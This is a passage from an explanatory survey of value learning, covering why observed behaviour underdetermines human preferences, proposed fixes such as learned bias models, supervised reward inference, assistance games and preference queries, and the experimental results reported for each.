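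The donut eater illustrates the proof. A system decides on each of ten days whether to serve a donut. If the person loves donuts, each day with one is worth 1 and each day without is worth 0. If the person hates them, the values are reversed. A system that serves donuts on s days scores s in the first case and 10 − s in the second. The best possible score is 10 in both, so the system's regret, the amount by which it falls short of that score, is 10 − s in the first case and s in the second. The two regrets always add up to 10, so one of them must be at least 5. The largest possible regret is 10, and a system minimizes its worst-case regret by serving donuts on five days, which gives a regret of 5 in either case.

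The general proof also pairs every reward function with its opposite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that collects a total of G over t steps under one function collects t − G under the other. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach under the first function. The policy's regrets under the two functions are M − G and G − m, which add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. The pairing works because both reward functions can produce the same observations. In Everitt and colleagues' proof, some error would make the two functions look identical to the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's, some planner would make people with opposite reward functions behave identically. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an even smaller example, in which there are two states and the agent has no information about which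 is valuable. No policy can do better than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a model that holds an archive of a person's life. If two possible versions of that person would leave the same archive but prefer different actions, any method that relies on the archive alone will be wrong at least half the time about one of them, however long the archive is. The result depends on the two archives being indistinguishable, and the paper stresses that it doesn't rule out learning someone's preferences.

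The regret bound is also easy to over-read, because it covers the worst case over every conceivable reward function, including absurd ones. A system that is justifiably 90% sure that the person loves donuts can serve them on all ten days with an expected regret of only 1. The bound shows only that this confidence must come from something other than behaviour. Everitt and colleagues thought their theorem unsurprising, and took it as a reason to state precisely how the observed reward relates to the true one. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft saw little new in its version of the bound, and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity.

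### Why simple explanations don't settle it

Scientists often face this kind of ambiguity and usually deal with it by preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor). Infinitely many rules fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but almost everyone expects 10 to come next. The donut-hater explanation seems needlessly complicated, so Occam's razor ought to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A system that favors simple explanations assigns a lower initial probability to those with longer programs, typically halving it for each extra bit.

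Their argument starts with a lower limit on the length of a compatible planner and reward function. Anyone who has a program for both can get the policy by adding a few instructions that run the planner on the reward function, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three donut explanations come very close to this limit, because a programmer can write each of them by adding a line or two to that program, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does".

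Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, that an absurd explanation adds 100 bits to it, and that the sensible explanation adds 1,000. The sensible explanation is then 900 bits longer than the absurd ones, so its starting probability is lower by a factor of 2^900. No behaviour can make up the difference, because all of the explanations predict the behaviour perfectly.

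A programmer can also take the sensible explanation, reverse the sign of its reward function, and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer. A system that favours short programs therefore has no firm reason to choose what a person wants over its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum length and that the mirror image is about as long as the original. Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the conversions between explanations in short programs. They admit that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Somebody could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long.

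Explanations that are "about as long" as each other can still differ enough in length to matter. A language with a built-in command for finding the highest value, and none for the lowest, might make the sensible explanation 20 bits shorter than its mirror image. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the sensible one would be about a million times more likely. A reviewer of the draft similarly objected that the constants in its theorems could be large and needed upper limits. But this advantage is not much help to a developer, because another language would favour the mirror image by the same margin, so whoever chose the language would in effect have chosen the answer.

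The remaining claim, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove it without a formal definition of "sensible", which would more or less solve the original problem. They argue for the conjecture in three ways.

One argument is that a full account of human bias contains a lot of numerical detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete explanation would have to specify how strong the effect is, for which people, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But much of this detail is already in the policy, so the argument depends on whether the explanation needs information that the policy lacks.

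Their better argument is that people who see the same behaviour disagree about it. They cite a study that found systematic differences between how Americans and Indians explained the same acts. Another study used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two people see the same behaviour and reach different conclusions, at least one of them must be adding something that isn't in the behaviour itself. It is less clear how much people add, and how often.

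They also point out that thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes, though they acknowledge that this is weak evidence. One reviewer at first found the assumption of extra complexity too strong but was persuaded by their reply. Another objected that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

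Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the person who acts regardless of reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude that person either, since their reward is zero everywhere. Requiring a simple planner favours the donut lover and the donut hater, who just take the highest or lowest reward. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three, but a programmer could still meet the requirement by using one absurd explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest.

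### The assumptions that bias models already contain

This doesn't contradict the results of Evans and colleagues or Chan and colleagues, because their systems began with normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues' program could conclude that Alice was naive, sophisticated or careless, but not that she hated every meal she chose, because that wasn't on its list of possible explanations. Chan and colleagues told their system, exactly or approximately, which bias each simulated person had. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains why somebody had to provide these assumptions.

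Stronger assumptions also let a system infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning a task and whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. From this assumption alone, an observer can work out which action the person prefers in each state, but nothing else about the person's preferences in general. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it can estimate the reward function itself, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state. The extra information comes from an assumption about how people make mistakes. (Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn biases from data, also needed assumptions, such as that people are close to rational.)

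Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that preferences can be inferred if a system starts with a few modest assumptions about planners and rewards and learns the rest from data. How many assumptions it needs is an open question, and the answer largely determines whether their result is a serious obstacle or a formality.

### Christiano's version of the argument

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considered an artificially easy version of the task, in which the system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought the problem was wide open even in this form, and very hard even for a person who makes simple decisions in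 a toy universe.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that too many answers fit the table, while Christiano doubted that anybody knows how to describe the right one. He argued that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolved because they helped people reproduce. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is therefore something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants an AI system to pursue. He expected modelling every way people fall short of their goals to be about as hard as modelling human behaviour completely. He thought cognitive science might one day provide an answer, but was more likely to show that the question was badly posed. Developers also can't get a model of human error by training for accuracy in the usual way, because two models that predict a person's behaviour equally well can disagree completely about which parts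 of it are mistakes.

Christiano accepted that a simple error model can work in a narrow area where people behave fairly rationally, and gave driving as an example. The later success of Google Maps with standard assumptions fits this view. He doubted that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences. This doubt was a judgement about how much error models can improve, and he presented it as a reason for more research.

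### Looking inside the person

If behaviour isn't enough, developers could use information about how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A player with a very strong hand must decide whether to match an opponent's bet. One player wants money, works out from the cards that winning is likely, and matches the bet. Another wants to flatter the opponent by losing, thinks the opponent probably has the better hand because they seem confident, and also matches the bet. The two want opposite things but act identically. Anyone who could inspect their reasoning would see that one is estimating the odds from the cards and the other from the opponent's manner.

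In a computer program, the names of the variables might show what they stand for. In a brain, somebody has to work out which patterns of activity stand for the cards and which for the opponent, a difficulty philosophers call symbol grounding. Deciding that a certain mental process counts as wanting also requires a normative assumption. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that the standard concept of preference is inadequate, then makes such a decision by defining values as mental representations that encode the brain's own value function.

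Armstrong developed this approach furthest, in a 2019 research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that the AI system does most of the inference about preferences, while people provide the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

Its basic unit is the *partial preference*, a person's mental comparison of two situations that differ in one respect. Someone who thinks "I'd rather be rich than poor", or avoids an alley for fear of being mugged, has a partial preference. Each is weighted by how strongly the person feels. Armstrong acknowledges that calling these comparisons preferences is a choice, and that nothing in nature requires it. The impossibility result doesn't apply to them because they are mental states, not behaviour.

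People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the system would get more by asking hypothetical questions. These have to be brief and neutral, because a long or leading question can create the preference it is meant to detect. The system would then group similar comparisons, extend each group to situations the person has never considered, put the weights on a common scale, and add everything up into one utility function.

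People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous or less prejudiced. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences and uses them to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic response, describes the procedure as sorting partial preferences by level and combining them from the top down. But a higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one. For example, a vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

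Armstrong wants the result to be adequate, and doesn't expect it to be elegant or uniquely correct. He fears that looking for an elegant theory would mean discarding real preferences to make the rest tidy. He chose a utility function as the final form because it tends to stay stable when a system modifies itself, though he accepts that human preferences look nothing like one.

### Wanting cake, and wanting not to want it

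A person who wants cake but wishes they didn't is a good test of the method. Suppose wanting the cake has a weight of 5, wanting to skip it to stay healthy has a weight of 3, and the wish not to want cake has a weight of w. Armstrong worked through a similar calculation for a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins in *Full toy model for preference learning*. In that calculation, a meta-preference reduces the weight of a preference it opposes by its own weight, but never below zero.

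If w is 1, wanting the cake still has a weight of 4, which is more than 3, so the utility function favours eating it. If w is 3, that weight falls to 2, and the function favours skipping the cake. But the person's liking for cake still counts, so a system that followed this function would still value a cake that did no harm to health. If w is 6, the liking no longer counts, so even a harmless cake has no value.

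The method thus gives a definite answer and leaves room for degrees of regret, which improves on Armstrong's earlier essay *Learning (meta-)preferences*. There he was unsure how to weigh the levels, so he assumed that higher ones always override lower ones. Under that rule, the faintest wish not to like cake would cancel any amount of liking it. The essay also treats something as a bias only if the person, at some level, considers it one. Its example of a conflict between higher levels is a diner who takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. If the largest slice were removed, the diner would leave that same slice, because it would then be the largest. Many people endorse the rule that a choice between two things shouldn't depend on a third. The diner breaks this rule, but most people would approve of the diner's manners and make an exception.

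The weights are the weak point, because nobody has measured them and their values depend on small decisions about how to measure them. The robot in the toy model gives different weights when the wording of a question changes, and Armstrong suggests that it might subtract the standard deviation of its answers from each weight. Suppose the person's desire for cake averages 5 but varies by 2 with hunger and wording, while the other weights hold steady. With w at 1, cake scores 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 and loses to health, which scores 3. Without the subtraction for variation, cake won by 4 to 3. Timing also matters. Armstrong defines the utility function for a particular moment, and notes that averaging over a short period gives too much influence to passing urges, while averaging over a long one leaves more room for manipulation and drift.

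Armstrong hopes that such choices won't matter much, because every reasonable version should avoid disaster. This is a fair answer for cake, where either verdict is tolerable, but it is less reassuring when the method has to extend a preference to unfamiliar cases. The toy robot ended up with utilities that Armstrong found odd for objects on the conveyor belt, because it had never compared a blue egg on the belt with one anywhere else. A critic of the agenda asked how a system could extend somebody's concern for conscious experience to arbitrary physical systems. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this.

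The most serious objection, raised by a reader of the toy model, is that people make systematic mistakes when they answer questions about themselves. For example, they struggle to use one scale consistently for things that differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and may not realize it. Until someone can read comparisons directly from the brain, the system has to rely on people's answers. Those answers are behaviour, so interpreting them requires another bias model, which also needs normative assumptions.

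### Values from evolution

A different proposal takes the assumptions from evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour and moral intuitions as products of natural selection. On this view, human values are the preferences about outcomes that people evolved to have, such as liking parks and mild weather, caring about fairness, and strongly objecting to everyone being killed. AI systems would complete an existing branch of science rather than settle old disputes in moral philosophy.

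The proposal includes a general theory of mistakes, which Armstrong's agenda lacks. Evolved preferences suit the conditions that produced them but can be mistakes in others. A craving for sugar and fat helped people when food was scarce, but now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. A system could therefore classify the desire for cake as an adaptation to conditions that no longer exist, without asking the person to rate anything.

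But the theory doesn't determine what the system should do next. It could respect the craving, respect the preference the person would have if evolution had adapted people to supermarkets, or develop a drug that removes the conflict. The proposal settles such cases by what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which is another normative assumption. It also includes two caveats. Evolved intuitions rank only some outcomes, so many different utility functions fit them, and the proposal's hypotheses are much easier to invent than to test.

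Armstrong and Mindermann mention a related idea, that apparent biases might be the best available choices in an ancestral environment. They reject it because it assumes people's goals roughly match evolution's. The evolutionary-psychology proposal avoids part of this objection because it counts the liking for sugar as a human value, not the reproductive success that the liking once served. However, selection presumably also produced hostility to outsiders, and a developer who keeps fairness but drops hostility is judging evolved preferences by some other standard.

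Philosophers have also drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments that treat a value's evolutionary origin as a reason to doubt it. They consider these among the best empirical arguments for changing people's values. Evolutionary psychology may explain why people want cake, but it can't show whether that explanation is a reason to give them cake.

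### Could people's shared judgements supply the assumptions?

People often agree about what is a mistake. If someone walks to a restaurant that turns out to be closed, nobody concludes that they wanted to stand outside it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and use it to support their case. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, so people who draw the same conclusion from the same behaviour must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from watching it.

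If people share the assumptions, developers may not have to write them out. Advice columns, apologies, memoirs and novels are full of people's judgments about mistakes, and language models train on vast amounts of such text. To predict it well, a model has to predict which actions the writers will regret or criticise, so it may have learned the shared assumptions.

Written verdicts don't refute the theorem, because they are behaviour too, and an anti-rational writer would get every one of them backwards. A developer who relies on them assumes that people are usually right when they call something a mistake. Few people would dispute this one short assumption, and it could replace a long list of biases and their strengths. If it works, Armstrong and Mindermann's result remains true but is only a small obstacle for developers.

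Whether it works depends on how far the agreement extends. People in Evans and colleagues' third experiment split almost evenly between donuts and the cafe. The research on the Allais paradox and on cultural differences also shows disagreement, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. People probably agree most about false beliefs, where the person would admit the mistake on learning the facts, and less about temptation, where a system most needs guidance.

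A language model may also be able to predict general opinion but not what a particular person wants. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) gave a language model a decision maker's past choices and asked it for recommendations in new problems. The model reliably learned the person's preferences in some regions of the problem and persistently failed in others. Models have improved greatly since then. The study also made the standard assumption that choices reveal preferences, so it did not test whether a model can recognise when a choice is a mistake.

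A better test would use people's verdicts on their own decisions. Researchers could record decisions as people make them, then return weeks later with the outcomes and any facts people lacked at the time, and ask them which decisions were mistakes. A language model would predict their answers from the original circumstances. If it has learned the shared assumptions, it should do at least as well as other people who see the same information, and rewording the question shouldn't change its predictions.

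The test would need cases in which the usual verdict is wrong. For example, two people might both let a gym membership lapse, one with regret and the other with relief, and the model would have to tell them apart using what each had said about exercise. The test would also need activities too new to appear in the training text, so that the model couldn't repeat memorised verdicts, and participants from several cultures. If the model predicted American participants' verdicts well and Indian participants' verdicts badly, it would have learned one group's assumptions, and a developer who used it would apply them to everyone else.

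## The case for learning biases or staying uncertain about preferences

Developers who accept that somebody has to supply normative assumptions can still try to keep them weak. They can have a system learn from data how people plan, instead of listing biases in advance. Or they can have it consider several possible accounts of a person's preferences while it continues to collect evidence.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a fixed list of biases can fail. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A system that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that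 the student can write it again.

### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs the probability of each move from each square. Its layers imitate the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation, but training can change the details of that calculation, so the network can learn, for example, to give distant rewards too little weight or to overestimate the chance that a move succeeds.

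If the researchers know the rewards on a map, they hold them fixed and adjust the network until its moves match the person's. On a new map, they then hold the trained network fixed and adjust the rewards until its moves match what the person did there. Suppose the network has learned from other maps, without being told about temptation, that people stop at tempting shops on the way to somewhere better. Alice's walk ended at the second donut store, so the adjustment should give the cafe a high reward, because otherwise the network would have gone to the nearer store.

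The method assumes that people plan in the same way on similar maps, so one network can be used for all of them. This is a strong assumption because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. Shah told AXRP that he couldn't formally define "the same", and that in practice it meant using a single network and relying on networks' tendency to learn simple patterns.

Even then, someone who gets the best result on every map could be maximizing one reward function or minimizing its opposite. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions:

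- The system knows what people wanted in some of the tasks. The researchers trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.
- People are close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies from biased people.

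Researchers can more easily know what reward a person is pursuing in a laboratory than in everyday life. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah, suggested paying participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of the same prize as one. The experiment would show how people plan when they want tickets, but the system would have to assume that they make plans about their health or careers in the same way.

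### Results in small mazes

The tests used simulated people. Some were optimal, and others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a version that made random errors according to the Boltzmann formula. The researchers used 8,000 demonstrations on random 14 × 14 maps, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty, and ran every test 10 times. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

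The table below lists the columns in Shah and colleagues' results table. It splits their averages by whether the simulated people made random errors.

| Source of the planner | Column in the paper | No random errors | Random errors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal people | Optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational people | Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 80% |
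| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network and rewards learned jointly, near-optimal start | Joint w/ init | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network and rewards learned jointly, no such start | Joint w/o init | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal people | VI | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But when people made no random errors, assuming optimality worked as well as learning, and when they did, the Boltzmann assumption came within a point of joint learning. This suggests that much of the gain came from not having to know whether people make random errors.

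Learning a systematic bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters, who resemble the smoker. The network trained on known rewards obtained about 99% for both naive and sophisticated discounters, compared with 77% and 75% under the Boltzmann assumption. Joint learning obtained only 76% and 77%. So in these tests, learning the bias helped substantially only when the network was told what people wanted in other tasks.

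Without the near-optimal start, joint learning produced worthless rewards, but it predicted people's moves on new maps better than any other version. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% with that start. This is good experimental support for Christiano's warning that accurate prediction doesn't reveal which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes.

Using a neural network instead of an exact calculation also lowered the reward. For an optimal person, the exact calculation obtained 98% of the possible reward and Algorithm 1 obtained 87%. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the second algorithm, but its table lists that number under "Coord w/ init", a variant that alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the rewards, and lists 88.5% under "Joint w/ init".) A loss of about ten points cancels most of the gain from learning biases. Shah and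 colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

The exact calculation did surprisingly well with people who were biased but made no random errors, even though it treated them as nearly optimal. This may be because, as Shah explains, success depended mainly on finding the best square on the map, and a person who ends up there reveals it even if they took an odd route. The mazes were therefore an easy test of the usual assumptions. It would be much harder to infer the preferences of somebody who rarely reaches the outcome they prefer, like the smoker who rarely abstains.

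### From behaviour straight to reward

If the learned planner loses so much accuracy, a developer could try to do without one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, so that it can predict the reward for new behaviour directly. One part of the network summarises what a person did, and another uses the summary to estimate the reward of any state. The system learns what people who behave in a given way tend to want, without representing their biases.

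The method can learn from gestures because it doesn't treat behaviour as an attempt to succeed. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed reaching towards the destination, without touching the object. A score of 0 meant the object was no closer to its destination than at the start, and 1 meant it had arrived. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for training on the true reward and zero or less for methods that imitate demonstrations. The method also worked when demonstrators circled the wrong place, as long as their error was regular enough to infer the right one.

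Schwarzer and colleagues also ran it on Shah and colleagues' mazes. It obtained nearly all the possible reward for every kind of simulated person, and matched or beat Algorithm 1 in all twelve conditions. So the ten-point loss came from the learned planner, and learning from examples can avoid that loss.

The method requires a lot of supervision. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward, which makes 12.8 million labels. Simple tasks needed fewer. When the demonstrators circled the wrong place and training was cut to 80 tasks with 100 labels each, a robot that only had to reach a point still scored 0.50, but the score of one that had to pick up and place an object fell from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labels didn't cover every state that the robot might explore, it sometimes found states with a high predicted reward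 and no real value. Labels are easy to get from a simulator, but Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to get them when nobody knows the true reward.

They also prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the method makes the best possible guess from the observed behaviour, but that guess is an average. The two gym members from Skalse and Abate's analysis behave identically, although without discounting, exercise is worth 14 to one and −0.5 to the other. If the training data contained equal numbers of each, the system would estimate the value of exercise at 6.75 and push both of them to go, even though the second person would be better off not going.

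The proof assumes that people behave the same way when the system is in use as they did when it was trained. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* observes that earlier work on inferring people's errors treats their policy as fixed, although people improve with practice. A system trained only on beginners could misread the same people after a year of practice.

For the smoker, someone would have to label training examples with what each person really wanted. If the labels came from choices, the system would learn that smokers want to smoke. Using people's considered judgments about their own lives would require the developer to make a normative assumption, that those judgments count as what they really want. Still, the method's main attraction is that labeling cases is probably easier than writing a theory of error that covers them all.

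### Assistance games

A system can also be useful without labels if it accounts for the possibility that it is wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a two-player game, now usually called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected total reward.

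The shared reward gives the machine a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it. It also avoids a silly consequence of copying a person's reward function. A robot that sees somebody make coffee every morning should help that person get coffee, and shouldn't want coffee itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper, argued in 2019 that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. (In a related model, the off-switch game, uncertainty about the reward gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.)

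Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain teaching with an example about office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. If the robot assumes the person chose as they would alone, it learns only that a paperclip is worth more than 0.5. If it began by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person.

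The person does better by making one of each. The robot then infers that the two items are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The person gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. An observer who expected efficient behaviour would call this choice a small mistake, but it effectively teaches the robot what the person values.

### Why doubt still requires a bias model

Another person values paperclips at 0.9 and staples at 0.1, but makes one of each out of a habit of choosing variety. The robot again makes 50 of each, worth 50 to this person, although 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. To tell whether the person is teaching it or acting out of habit, the robot needs to know how likely this person is to make each choice under each possible set of preferences, which a bias model specifies.

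Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original solution is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Their version allows for people who make errors, but the robot must know the probability of each action given the value of the person's options, for example through the Boltzmann formula. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise begins its analysis of the game by assuming that both players know the parameters of the person's bounded rationality.

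A wrong model can also remove the uncertainty that is supposed to keep the machine safe. An assistant that uses the Boltzmann formula soon becomes almost certain that the smoker wants to smoke, and then has no reason to ask. The assistant followed the rules of the game throughout, but it became almost certain because its model did not include temptation.

The assistant could stay uncertain about preferences by considering more than one bias model. Temptation and a genuine liking for smoking can predict exactly the same record, so if the assistant starts with a 20% probability for temptation and 80% for liking, those probabilities stay the same however many cigarettes it sees. It then has a reason to ask the smoker. Staying uncertain about preferences therefore requires staying uncertain about biases, and somebody has to decide which biases to include and how likely each one is. The list has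 to contain something close to the truth.

A machine can get stuck if it reads a person's actions too literally, even when the person is perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who are building one of two block shapes together and have one block each left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted A would certainly do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time.

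If the robot initially gave A a probability of 0.2, it now gives it 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had started on top, A would have been impossible. The person has no way to get A built if the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person is trying to be understood. Somebody who wanted B could have removed all doubt by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. The robot therefore identifies the goal after one move, whatever it believed at the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the approach is optimal in games where people can signal every goal without penalty, but they tested it only on this kind of block building. The model still uses the Boltzmann formula, in the limit where the person is perfectly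 rational. It can also lead to the opposite error, as with the person who chose variety out of habit. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier worries of this kind, but argue that the robot at least becomes more responsive to what people do.

### Larger games

Assistance games are hard to compute, so for years most studies used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see.

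A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, since its early attempts to place blocks were usually wrong. AssistanceZero uses one neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next move, and a separate search procedure to plan from those predictions. With a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also liked how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one wrong block, it often removed other wrong blocks.

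The assistant had to train with a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. Two were trained to build well, one of them as an approximation to Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted real people's moves badly and finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Three models that copied recorded players predicted single moves much better, but their small errors accumulated and they finished only 13 to 18%. The best assistants came from training with models that combined copying with planning, which finished 40 to 44%. In this large assistance game, a human model partly learned from data was a good basis for training the assistant, unlike the standard assumption about human choice.

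The recordings covered only 18 sessions by five people, which is encouragingly little data. However, the researchers showed each player a blueprint of the house to build, so they knew the reward, as in Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1, and no player wanted one house while building another. The study shows that a machine with a good model of how people pursue goals can handle enormous uncertainty about what the goal is, but it doesn't test whether a machine can find out that a person is pursuing the wrong goal.

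Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach for language models. Chat messages would be the moves, one language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained over a whole conversation would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. Related work in 2026 already trains assistants with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most of these users are language models told to play a role, and presents the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects how well an assistant works with people.

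In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), small assistants met more of the requirements on task checklists when they trained with specially trained simulators. Rewards taken directly from the simulated user also worked better than those from an outside judge, and needed much less computation. The simulator is then both a model of human behaviour, with whatever biases it has learned, and the source of the assistant's objective. The checklists don't test whether it distinguishes what users want from their mistakes.

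### Asking people directly

By the time of the AXRP interview, Shah had come to doubt his method, and said he wouldn't bet that it would matter for aligning very capable AI. He had more confidence in a system that infers preferences as one part of trying to help. If asked to design a city, such a system would read about urban planning, survey future residents and check its plans with the person in charge. Watching people act would provide much less than a fifth of its evidence.

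Robotics researchers have begun to work out what such a system should ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. From the demonstrations, the robot works out which features the person taught well and which they neglected, and a language model helps it identify the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate for distance to people, and assumes that a nearby apple doesn't matter. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in distance to people, asks which is better, and explains what to look at.

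In simulations, this way of choosing questions beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with real users, the better starting estimates and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. An earlier approach, in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), asked people for new demonstrations instead, which is harder for someone who has already struggled to demonstrate everything at once.

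When a person neglects a feature, they may not care about it or may not have noticed it. A robot can distinguish these cases by asking a question, which is an advantage over watching. It can do this because its designers gave it a list of possible features and an explicit bias model, in which people may attend to some features and ignore others. The designers also assumed that people answer according to the Boltzmann formula.

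Those assumptions are reasonable for coffee, where people have little reason to give a misleading answer once they know what to look at. They are weaker for the smoker, who might say "abstain" on Sunday evening and "smoke" at nine on Monday morning. Asking more questions would show the assistant precisely when the smoker gives each answer, but to act on that information, the assistant would still have to assume which answer expresses the smoker's preference.

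## The case that people have no complete set of preferences to model

The approaches described so far all produce a reward or utility function, which ranks every pair of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people have such a ranking. A person may have no ranking of two careers, may want a cigarette while wanting to be rid of the craving, and may have no idea what a computer keyboard is worth until somebody names a price. If people have no complete ranking, a system that infers one has invented part of it.

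Decision theorists call preferences *incomplete* when they leave some pairs of options unranked, meaning that neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom.

### Two careers and an extra $1,000

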